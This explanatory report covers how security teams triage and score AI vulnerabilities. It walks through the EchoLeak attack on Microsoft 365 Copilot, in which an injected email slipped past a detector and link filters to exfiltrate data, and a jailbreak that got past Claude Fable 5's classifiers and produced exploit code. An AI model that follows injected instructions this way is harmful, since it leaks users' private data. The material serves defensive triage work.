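# Triage of AI security findings: ranking flaws by exploitability, impact and legal exposure, and scheduling the fixes

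## What does a team decide when it triages an AI security finding?

A team that triages AI security findings decides which weaknesses in an AI system the organisation will deal with, in what order, by when, and who will do the work. The AI system includes the model, the software that serves it, the tools it can use and the data it reads. A finding is a reported weakness in any of these. Findings come from the company's own testers, automated scans, outside researchers, and incidents in which somebody has already used the weakness.

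Teams triage because reports arrive faster than engineers can fix the flaws. Submissions to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to the US standards agency, NIST (2026). Its analysts processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025, and in April 2026 the agency stopped trying to analyse every one. Nearly all of these flaws are in ordinary software, but the engineers who patch it often have to repair the company's chatbot too. AI tools now find many of the flaws, and also generate convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other open-source projects, warns that some projects are already stuck at triage because a single weak report can take hours or days to rule out.

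### From report to closure

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes a finding in a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders in the back office. A researcher gives the chatbot text that it wrongly treats as an instruction, and it returns another customer's order details. Getting an AI system to follow text from an untrusted source in this way is called prompt injection. Because the chatbot acts through a tool, it also counts as an agent, the usual name for AI systems that send email, run code or query databases.

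The next steps vary by company, but the *PSIRT Case Lifecycle*, the procedure published by the software company GitLab for its product security team, is a realistic guide. An analyst confirms receipt and checks whether the report has enough detail to act on, which reports about AI products often lack. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it (a website, a programming interface, another company's product) and the location. Most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the forms had a place for that.

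Then someone has to reproduce the flaw. For the chatbot, a tester sets up two customer accounts and tries to read one customer's order from the other's session. CNCF advises maintainers to give low priority to any report without a working demonstration, and to check the demonstrations they do get, since some that its contributors receive never use the real application. A written threat model, which states what the system is supposed to withstand, lets the team reject other reports quickly. For example, an attack that only works for someone who already has administrator rights may not be a vulnerability. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, considers it reasonable to decline a report if the reporter gets a summary of the analysis and a chance to appeal.

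Removing duplicates is hard because reports of the same flaw can look different. Ten researchers may each send a differently worded prompt that extracts another customer's order. If one permission check would stop them all, they are one finding, and counting them separately inflates the queue. Some attack texts also work on models from several developers, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so a single report then calls for separate repairs by companies that rarely share reports with each other.

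The team now rates the finding. GitLab's engineers work out which versions the flaw affects, how easily an attacker could use it and what damage it could do, and then record a score. Language models did poorly at this step in the tests in *Narratives Mislead* (2026), so an overloaded team takes a risk by handing it to one. The best prompting method gave the right severity level to 49.58% of bug bounty reports (reports from outside researchers whom companies pay for finding flaws), only ten points better than answering "medium" every time. Every prompting method overrated at least 45% of the reports. Part of the cause is how people write the reports, since "could lead to remote code execution" sounds urgent even when nobody has shown that the flaw does so.

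After rating a finding, the triager finds an owner and sets a date for the fix. Under CNCF's rule, whoever owns the code is responsible for the fix and should receive a clear explanation, a working demonstration and a severity rating. Triage has deadlines too. GitLab allows 5 days for the first look, then 10 days to assess a critical or high-severity report and 20 for anything lower, so two weeks can pass before an engineer starts on a serious flaw. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, or the public knows of it, the team opens an incident instead of queuing the report.

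The owner has three ways to respond:

- A fix removes the flaw or its cause. Here, the order tool checks in code that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
- A temporary mitigation lowers the chance or the damage of an attack until a fix is in place. The company could switch off order lookup for a week.
- Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to leave the flaw unfixed for a stated time.

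While the owner works on a fix, GitLab's security engineers look for variants of the flaw elsewhere in the product. They then review the fix and send it back to the owner if it falls short. The case closes only after a fix has passed review and reached customers, or after someone has accepted the risk.

### Severity, exploitability, risk and urgency

People use severity, exploitability, risk and urgency interchangeably, and triage goes wrong when they do. Severity is how bad the result would be if somebody exploited the flaw, regardless of how likely that is. Exploitability is how easily and reliably an attacker can use the flaw. Risk combines likelihood and damage for a particular organisation. Urgency is how soon that organisation has to act.

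Suppose a library that loads model files has a flaw, and anyone who gets it to open a doctored file can run code on the server. The flaw's severity is close to the maximum, and its exploitability is also high because a working exploit is on the web. A company that loads only models it trained itself, from storage that outsiders cannot write to, still runs little risk and can wait for the next routine update. A company that lets customers upload models should act today. If the first company plans to start allowing uploads on Monday, its risk this week is still small, but the repair is now urgent because it has to be in place by then.

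CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a similar case, in which a developer's product never uses the vulnerable part of a library. The library's maker rightly wants a patch out quickly, but the developer has little reason to hurry.

### CVE, CVSS, KEV, EPSS and SSVC

Security teams lean on five public schemes, all of them built for ordinary software. Each answers a different question.

*Which flaw is this?* CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that vendors, scanners and customers use the same name for it. Software vendors, open-source projects and bug bounty companies can become authorised to assign identifiers. A team can't tell from the identifier how much a flaw matters.

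A team decides how severe the flaw is technically. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and in current versions 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NIST's published scores cover only a flaw's innate characteristics, and when a vendor withholds all detail, NIST's analysts assume the worst and enter a 10.0.

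*Has anyone attacked it?* The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw is added only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A real attacker's failed attempt counts as exploitation, but published exploit code doesn't. Federal agencies have patching deadlines based partly on the catalogue, and CISA (2026) revised those rules in June.

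The team judges how likely an attack is soon. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates each day the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given CVE within 30 days. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* treats this estimate as one input to a decision. EPSS does not measure the damage an attack would do.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing what to do about a flaw. A company running the software considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed its system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and what harm an attack would do to people and to the company's essential work. The answers lead directly to one of four actions, which CERT/CC calls defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate, without a numerical score. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*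 describes the agency's own version, which has somewhat different inputs and the outcomes Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

### Where the flaw lies and who can fix it

Handling a flaw in ordinary software usually involves two parties. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the vendor prepares patches and workarounds, and the deployer (the organisation that runs the product) applies them. AI products often add a third party, the developer of the underlying model, whom the deployer may know only as the supplier of an API. Which of them can act depends on where the flaw is.

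| Location | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software around the model | A login bug opens one user's chat history to another | The software vendor, or the deployer if it wrote the code |
| The agent's permissions and tools | An order tool returns any customer's order | The deployer, or the vendor where the product comes with fixed permissions |
| The data and retrieval layer | A planted document steers an assistant that searches company files | The deployer, which controls what the assistant can search and who can add to it |
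| The model's own behaviour | A jailbreak: a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards against harmful output | The model developer, by retraining; a deployer can usually only filter, restrict or change models |
| The supply chain | A downloaded model file hides malicious code | The supplier, with a clean version that the deployer must install; the deployer can also drop the component |

According to CVE Board minutes, a working group of the CVE Program, which catalogues known vulnerabilities, found that most problems lie in applications of models rather than in the models. This is good news for deployers, because the application is the part they can usually change.

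The retrieval layer has no close counterpart in older software. Many assistants search a store of documents and paste the results into the model's prompt before answering, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a document to the store can therefore get text into the prompt. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a catalogue entry on prompt injection, advises treating any outside source that may hold untrusted data as potentially malicious.

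Flaws in a model's behaviour are awkward to assign. The deployer sees the problem but cannot retrain the model unless it holds the weights. The developer can retrain it but may not want the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that covered AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

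A finding can also combine a flaw in the model's behaviour with a flaw in permissions, so the triager has to choose which team gets the ticket. In the order-lookup case, the model obeyed text it should have ignored, and the tool handed over a record without checking who was asking. The ticket should go to the team that runs the order tool, even if the researcher's write-up focuses on the prompt, because that team can add a check in ordinary code that holds whatever the model does. Sending the report to the model developer might, after some months, make the trick work less often.

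### Why AI findings strain the process

Many attacks on models work only some of the time. Testers call the share of attempts that succeed the attack success rate. A low rate makes a finding hard to reproduce, and the rest of triage depends on reproducing it. If an attack works once in 20 attempts on average and the attempts are independent, a triager who tries it 10 times has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95 to the power of 10) and may close a valid report. An attacker who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Retesting after a fix also takes many attempts, since a tester needs 59 to have a 95% chance of catching an attack that still works at that rate. CERT/CC's SSVC treats an exploit with a very low probability of total control as giving only partial control. That seems fair if the attacker gets one try, but far too lenient if the attacker can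 easily retry many times.

Severity also depends on what the system can reach. The injected text that exposes a customer's order in one product does almost nothing in a chatbot with no tools and no private data. When the output itself is the harm, severity also depends on the audience. Barlow contrasts hateful language in marketing for a children's book with the same words on an internal page. A score published in advance cannot account for these differences, which is why AI-specific severity scales exist. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that reports should include an exploit, because machine-learning systems are more likely than ordinary software to be unique to their users, and defenders often cannot tell whether they have a flaw without trying the exploit.

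Many AI findings have no CVE, the identifier a team uses to look up an ordinary vulnerability's score, its probability of exploitation and any known attacks. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that the accepted definition of a vulnerability leaves out much of what goes wrong with models, and proposes the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended design. The CVE Program's working group has drafted a playbook on when AI problems should get an identifier, with prompt injection among its main subjects. Until a finding has a CVE, it cannot be listed in KEV, however often attackers use it, and it has no EPSS estimate, so an empty search result is not evidence of safety. The team can still use CVSS and SSVC, but has to supply the inputs itself.

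The last difficulty is that flaws in a model's behaviour often can't be fully patched. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code and show that the old attack fails. But a language model takes in its instructions and data as the same kind of text and, as CIRCL notes, often cannot tell which text is malicious. Retraining and filters can make an attack succeed less often without ruling it out. So when a team closes a finding about model behaviour, the attack often still works some of the time. The team should record the remaining success rate and who decided it was low enough.

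## How severe is a flaw in an AI product?

To rate severity, a team assumes the attack has worked and looks at what the attacker gets. For a flaw in an AI product, the team can use the tables Microsoft applies to its own products, score the flaw with CVSS like any other software flaw, or use AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for agents. These methods can disagree even about a well-documented flaw. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams), is a good test case.

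### What EchoLeak allowed

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. Researchers at the startup Aim Security discovered that an outsider could exploit this by emailing an employee, and they describe the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The email's instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, so Microsoft's prompt-injection detector let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, and put sensitive data into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

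Microsoft had defences at the later steps too. One filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but it allowed a Teams service that fetched outside pages on request.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so the researchers call the attack zero-click. It could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails and documents Copilot had retrieved. As far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented it. Nobody seems to have used it in a real attack; *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of any.

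### Microsoft's severity tables

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, often called its AI bug bar, rates flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, it is Important. The same two ratings apply to input perturbation, where an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gets it wrong. EchoLeak is Critical on this scale. The flaw in the order-lookup chatbot is also Critical, because the customer whose order leaks plays no part in the attack.

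The severity of a prompt injection depends on its impact. Because any text in a prompt is there to influence the output, Microsoft (2025) treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action. By this standard, a shopper who gets a store's chatbot to write poetry has not found a vulnerability. The first version of Microsoft's classification, from 2023, also excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker sees. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* suggests reporting those to the product team as ordinary bugs.

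Microsoft doesn't always follow its own rule about clicks. In June 2026 it assigned a CVE to SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search. If a victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft domain, the attacker could take emails, calendar entries and indexed files. That would be Important under the table, but Microsoft rated it critical under its own severity system, The Next Web reported. The CVSS scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

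Microsoft describes the tables as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. That may explain the higher rating, because needing one click on a link that mail filters trust is a small obstacle for an attacker. A team that adopts the tables should also allow itself to depart from them, and record its reasons when it does.

A second group of tables covers attackers who learn secret information by querying the model. Here the rating depends on how confidential that information is.

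| What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a certain record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Unknown details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A full training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |
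| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

A finding counts only if the attacker reaches a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", though Microsoft doesn't set a figure. The attack must also go through the model. If somebody downloads the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft rates that as an ordinary information leak. A company must classify its data before it can use the table, and many triagers will find that nobody has decided whether the support transcripts used for fine-tuning are "general" or "confidential".

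The tables also overlap. Suppose a crafted message makes a chatbot reveal what another customer typed. An analyst could classify this as input extraction, which is rated Important at worst, or as prompt injection that takes another user's data with no interaction, which is rated Critical. Both readings fit the text, so a team needs a rule for such cases, and taking the higher rating is safer.

In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot) as a vulnerability, but it no longer does. This rules out a common type of report, and the change makes sense. If the prompt contains a password, the flaw is that somebody put it there. The flaw is a missing permission check when only the prompt stops the chatbot from showing one customer's data to another.

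Microsoft does not rate the severity of harmful content. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system. Its concerns include hate speech, self-harm, election falsehoods, and weapons information that the public cannot readily find. A jailbreak that produces such weapons information and one that produces slurs can therefore both be in scope without being ranked against each other. Some organisations have built separate scales for jailbreaks.

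CVSS doesn't measure reputational or regulatory harm, as Barlow notes, and the safety metric in version 4.0 covers physical injury that results from exploiting a technical flaw. Her employer, the bug bounty company Intigriti, draws up a separate severity table with each customer, based on the kind of harm, who would see the output and what that customer fears most. A bank and an entertainment app can then rate the same output differently, which means nobody can compare their ratings.

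### Why EchoLeak has two CVSS scores

EchoLeak's two official CVSS scores fall in different severity bands, even though a data leak should be easy to score because CVSS measures loss of confidentiality directly. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (Critical) when it published the CVE on 11 June 2025. NIST's analysts scored it 7.5 (High) a month later.

Both scores use CVSS version 3.1, and the change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page on the tracking site CVEFeed, shows where they part. Microsoft and NIST agree that an attacker can work over the network, without difficulty, without an account and without any action by the user. They agree that the loss of confidentiality is high and that the system stays available. They disagree on two points. Microsoft recorded a change of scope, which means that the attack reaches resources beyond the authority of the flawed component, and NIST did not.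 Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker can alter something, where NIST recorded none. Running the four combinations through the CVSS formula shows what each choice is worth:

| | No loss of integrity | Low loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NIST) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Neither choice makes the flaw Critical by itself. The vectors (the strings of codes that record each choice) don't include reasons, but both choices are easy to argue either way. The scope changes if Copilot, the mailbox and the file store are separate components, because the attack then crosses a boundary, but not if Microsoft 365 is a single system that the employee was already entitled to search. As for integrity, the attacker controls part of Copilot's answer but doesn't alter any stored file.

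In its full vector, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft also rated the exploit as unproven and noted that an official fix exists. CVSS 3.1 lets scorers adjust for both, which lowers 9.3 to a third score, 8.1. The "unproven" rating is hard to reconcile with the working demonstration that Aim had sent to Microsoft, but changing it to "proof of concept" raises the score only to 8.4.

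Conflicting severity scores can change how soon a flaw gets fixed. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from a company that sells vulnerability scanning, has 9.3 at the top and lists 7.5 as the primary score further down. A company that starts emergency work at 9.0 would either respond immediately or wait for the next sprint, depending on which field its software reads. When scores conflict, the triager should compare the vectors and decide which description fits the company's own system, rather than average the scores, because the average would match neither description.

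Microsoft and NIST both scored EchoLeak's user interaction as "none", which is debatable. The attack needs no click, but it does need the employee to ask Copilot something. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" or "required" for user interaction. Version 4.0 adds a middle level, "passive", for limited and involuntary involvement such as viewing a page that an attacker has altered. Anyone rescoring EchoLeak under version 4.0 would have to choose between "none" and "passive", and the choice would affect the score.

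### How Microsoft fixed it

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the fix that month. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who said the process took five months and called that "on the (very) high side". He attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams inside Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. A Critical rating doesn't help much until the company knows which team should fix the flaw.

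Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE record has a tag marking the product as a hosted service, but the advice on the CVEFeed page is still to update Copilot to the latest version and apply patches promptly. A team that turns such advice straight into tickets will create one that nobody can complete. Customers can instead confirm the fix with the supplier and check whether their own assistants have the same weakness.

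Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked style of link from outside content, and lets customers restrict its use of external messages in some settings. The first change fits Microsoft's general approach of blocking known leak routes in ordinary code, which works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, the company blocked that route and then similar ones, such as certain untrusted links.

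Even after the EchoLeak fix, Copilot still reads strangers' emails and the employee's own files as part of the same prompt. Gruss calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the basic design flaw". SearchLeak, a year later, was another way to get data out of the same product. A team closing a finding like EchoLeak should therefore record which route the fix closed and keep a separate entry for the design weakness, with its own severity.

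### How AIVSS works

CVSS describes a flaw, but the damage also depends on what kind of agent the flaw is in. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to take this into account. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026), and the security vendor Spektion still described it as current in mid-2026.

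An assessor works through five steps:

1. Score the flaw with CVSS version 4.0 to get the base, *B*. Scores from version 3.1 are not comparable, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores will do. Version 4.0 rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, and OWASP wants the second part to cover everything the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents.
2. Rate the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1, and add them up to get *F*.
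3. Choose a threat multiplier, *T*: 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
4. Calculate the uplift, which is (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*. The first term is the room left between the base and the maximum score, and the agent's capabilities fill part of it.
5. Add the uplift to the base and multiply by a mitigation factor, *M*: 1 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has validated. The default is 1. Round the result to one decimal place.

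In full:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*) × *M*

The severity bands are the same as in CVSS, where Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9 and anything lower is Low.

In the order-lookup chatbot example, an attacker with an ordinary customer account can easily read any customer's order over the internet but cannot change anything. This flaw scores 7.1 in CVSS 4.0. The table gives the ten factors, what the ends of each scale mean, and plausible ratings for two versions of the chatbot. The first can only look up orders. The second can also write to the order database, and it issues refunds and changes delivery addresses without anyone's approval.

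| Factor | 0 means | 1 means | Lookup only | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every change | It acts alone in production | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Structured input only | Plain-language prompts drive its tools | 1 | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
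| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | High variance, weak guardrails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Full traceability | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | It can assume other roles | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | Complex work with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Static | It can alter its tools or code | 0 | 0 |
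| **Total (*F*)** | | | **3** | **5** |

The researcher has demonstrated the attack, so *T* is 0.97, and the company has no working mitigation, so *M* is 1. For the lookup-only chatbot, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.3 × 0.97, or 0.84. Adding that to 7.1 gives 7.9, which is High.

If autonomy and tools each rise from 0 to 1 and the other factors stay the same, the uplift becomes 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.41, and the score is 8.5. The agent can now change orders unsupervised instead of just reading them, but the score rises by 0.6 and stays in the same band. At this base score, raising any one factor from 0 to 1 adds only 0.28.

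The score rises further when the assessor returns to step 1 and rescores the base, because an injection that can alter or delete orders is also a worse flaw under CVSS. One of OWASP's examples, with the same access conditions as the chatbot and a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, has a base score of 8.7. With that base, the uplift shrinks to 0.63 but the total is 9.3, which is Critical. Updating only the agent factors therefore underrates the change, although updating the base as well arguably counts the same tools twice, once for the damage they make possible and once as a factor.

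Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw barely changes its AIVSS score. Moving *T* from 0.97 to 1 adds less than 0.05 to any of these chatbot scores. OWASP's reason is that attackers can quickly reuse a demonstrated prompt injection, since it is plain language and needs no compiling. OWASP may be right about the threat, but a team cannot use AIVSS to tell which flaws are under attack.

Second, mitigations greatly affect the score. A strong mitigation caps it at 6.7, so no finding with one can rate above Medium, and a partial mitigation rules out Critical. The write-access chatbot falls from 9.3 to 7.7 with a partial mitigation and to 6.3 with a strong one. Whoever decides that a prompt filter counts as "strong" therefore has more influence on the result than whoever rates the ten factors. OWASP requires mitigations to be validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions.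 EchoLeak got past a detector, a link filter and a browser rule, a combination that a confident assessor might have called strong before January 2025.

AIVSS accounts for mitigations and the state of exploits, so its result is closer to a rough measure of risk than to severity alone. A team that later adjusts for likelihood and existing defences should leave *T* and *M* at their defaults, or it will count those factors twice.

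### Are the scores more precise than they should be?

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank findings without measuring the distance between them, so going from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore says "Do not average scores across findings" and tells teams to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. It still advises them to act on a difference that crosses a severity boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2.

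The warning applies only to the finished score, but the formula subtracts, multiplies and adds numbers that are themselves ordinal. It assumes that a partly autonomous agent is half as worrying as a fully autonomous one, and that poor logging matters as much as powerful tools. OWASP offers no data for either assumption. It does say that the mitigation floor of 0.67 is provisional, set by consensus among the designers and awaiting calibration.

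Relying on the bands doesn't solve this, because small judgements can move a finding across a boundary. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider plants false documents in the database that a public-relations agent consults. The base is 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5, and the result is 8.9, just short of Critical. Rating the agent's tools at 1 instead of 0.5 would raise the score to 9.1, which is Critical. OWASP also gives the agent the full point for self-modification because it retrieves text from the poisoned database, although the rubric reserves that point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. Rating self-modification at 0.5 would lower the original score to 8.7.

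OWASP makes a bigger mistake in another example, where an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1 and the final score is 7.1, so OWASP presents this as a case where the agent matters more than the flaw. But the base is low partly because the assessor recorded active user interaction, reasoning that "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". CVSS counts interaction only by people other than the attacker. With no user interaction, the base score is 6.3 and the AIVSS score is 8.6. Since the scheme's designers misread this metric, triagers could too, and here the error lowered the base score by about four points.

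The scores also bunch together at the top. On CVSS alone, three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. A real backlog should spread out more, because OWASP picked serious scenarios and assumed no effective mitigations. But a company with highly capable agents and few validated defences is in much the same position as the examples, so nearly everything on its list will be urgent.

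Supporters of AIVSS argue that teams need some way to rate agents now, and that this system builds on what they already know. Lakera says that AIVSS stays close to CVSS, so teams don't have to learn new terms, and that it reflects the cascading effects of autonomous behaviour, which CVSS misses. Lakera sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the system being adopted, but its argument is reasonable. In many companies, the alternative is an analyst's rating of "high" with no explanation. Microsoft's tables avoid decimals but still leave analysts to choose between overlapping rows.

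A better defence of the score is that it comes with its inputs. CVSS records each choice, so anyone can trace EchoLeak's 9.3 and 7.5 to two specific disagreements, and AIVSS does the same for the agent. The breakdown also helps a triager choose a fix, even if the exact score is wrong. When the uplift is much larger than the base, OWASP advises cutting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the technical flaw will barely lower the risk.

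This makes AIVSS more useful as a worksheet than as a ranking. A team can record the severity band and the ten ratings, then move each doubtful rating by half a step and recalculate. If the band stays the same, the exact score doesn't matter. If it changes, someone who knows the system should make the decision and sign it. OWASP seems to be heading in a similar direction, since it is also drafting a decision tree based on SSVC to turn the severity bands into actions.

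## How severe is a jailbreak, and who grades it?

CVSS is poorly suited to jailbreaks because it scores what an attack does to a computer system, such as leaking secrets, changing data or taking the service down. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets a working plan for sabotaging a power station. The company that runs the chatbot has lost no secrets, its data is intact and the service is still up, so all three impacts are rated "none" and the CVSS score is 0.0.

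An analyst who finds that absurd could count the bypassed safeguard as a loss of integrity. For an attack that anyone can easily carry out over the internet, CVSS 3.1 then gives 5.3 if the loss is low and 7.5 if it is high. But a jailbreak that produced a rude poem would get the same scores, because the formula doesn't cover what the output lets somebody do. Some bounty programmes have written their own scales. 0DIN, which receives hundreds of submissions a month, grades them with a scoring system it designed as a CVSS for jailbreaks. It later had to add seven attributes for kinds of harm that the earlier version missed.

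In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took a leading model offline for more than two weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

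On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

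The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the technology foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

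### What the two sides disagreed about

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing. It said the technique was narrow and had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks, and said no tester had yet found one for Fable 5.

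Two weeks of testing supported most of this but also showed that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

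The exploit code is still awkward for Anthropic, which lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. The classifiers failed to block it here, even if attackers could have got the same help elsewhere.

Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic was rating the jailbreak's output, while the officials seem to have been rating the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block. Their worry is also reasonable, because a jailbreak that produces something harmless may also produce something worse. Somebody would have to try the same technique on more dangerous tasks to settle the matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. The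 government's letter gave no specifics, so outsiders can't check its case.

Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this suspicion to the company. If the suspicion was correct, a fix would have been urgent even for a jailbreak of modest severity.

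The argument ended without a ruling on severity. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026) that a licence was "no longer required".

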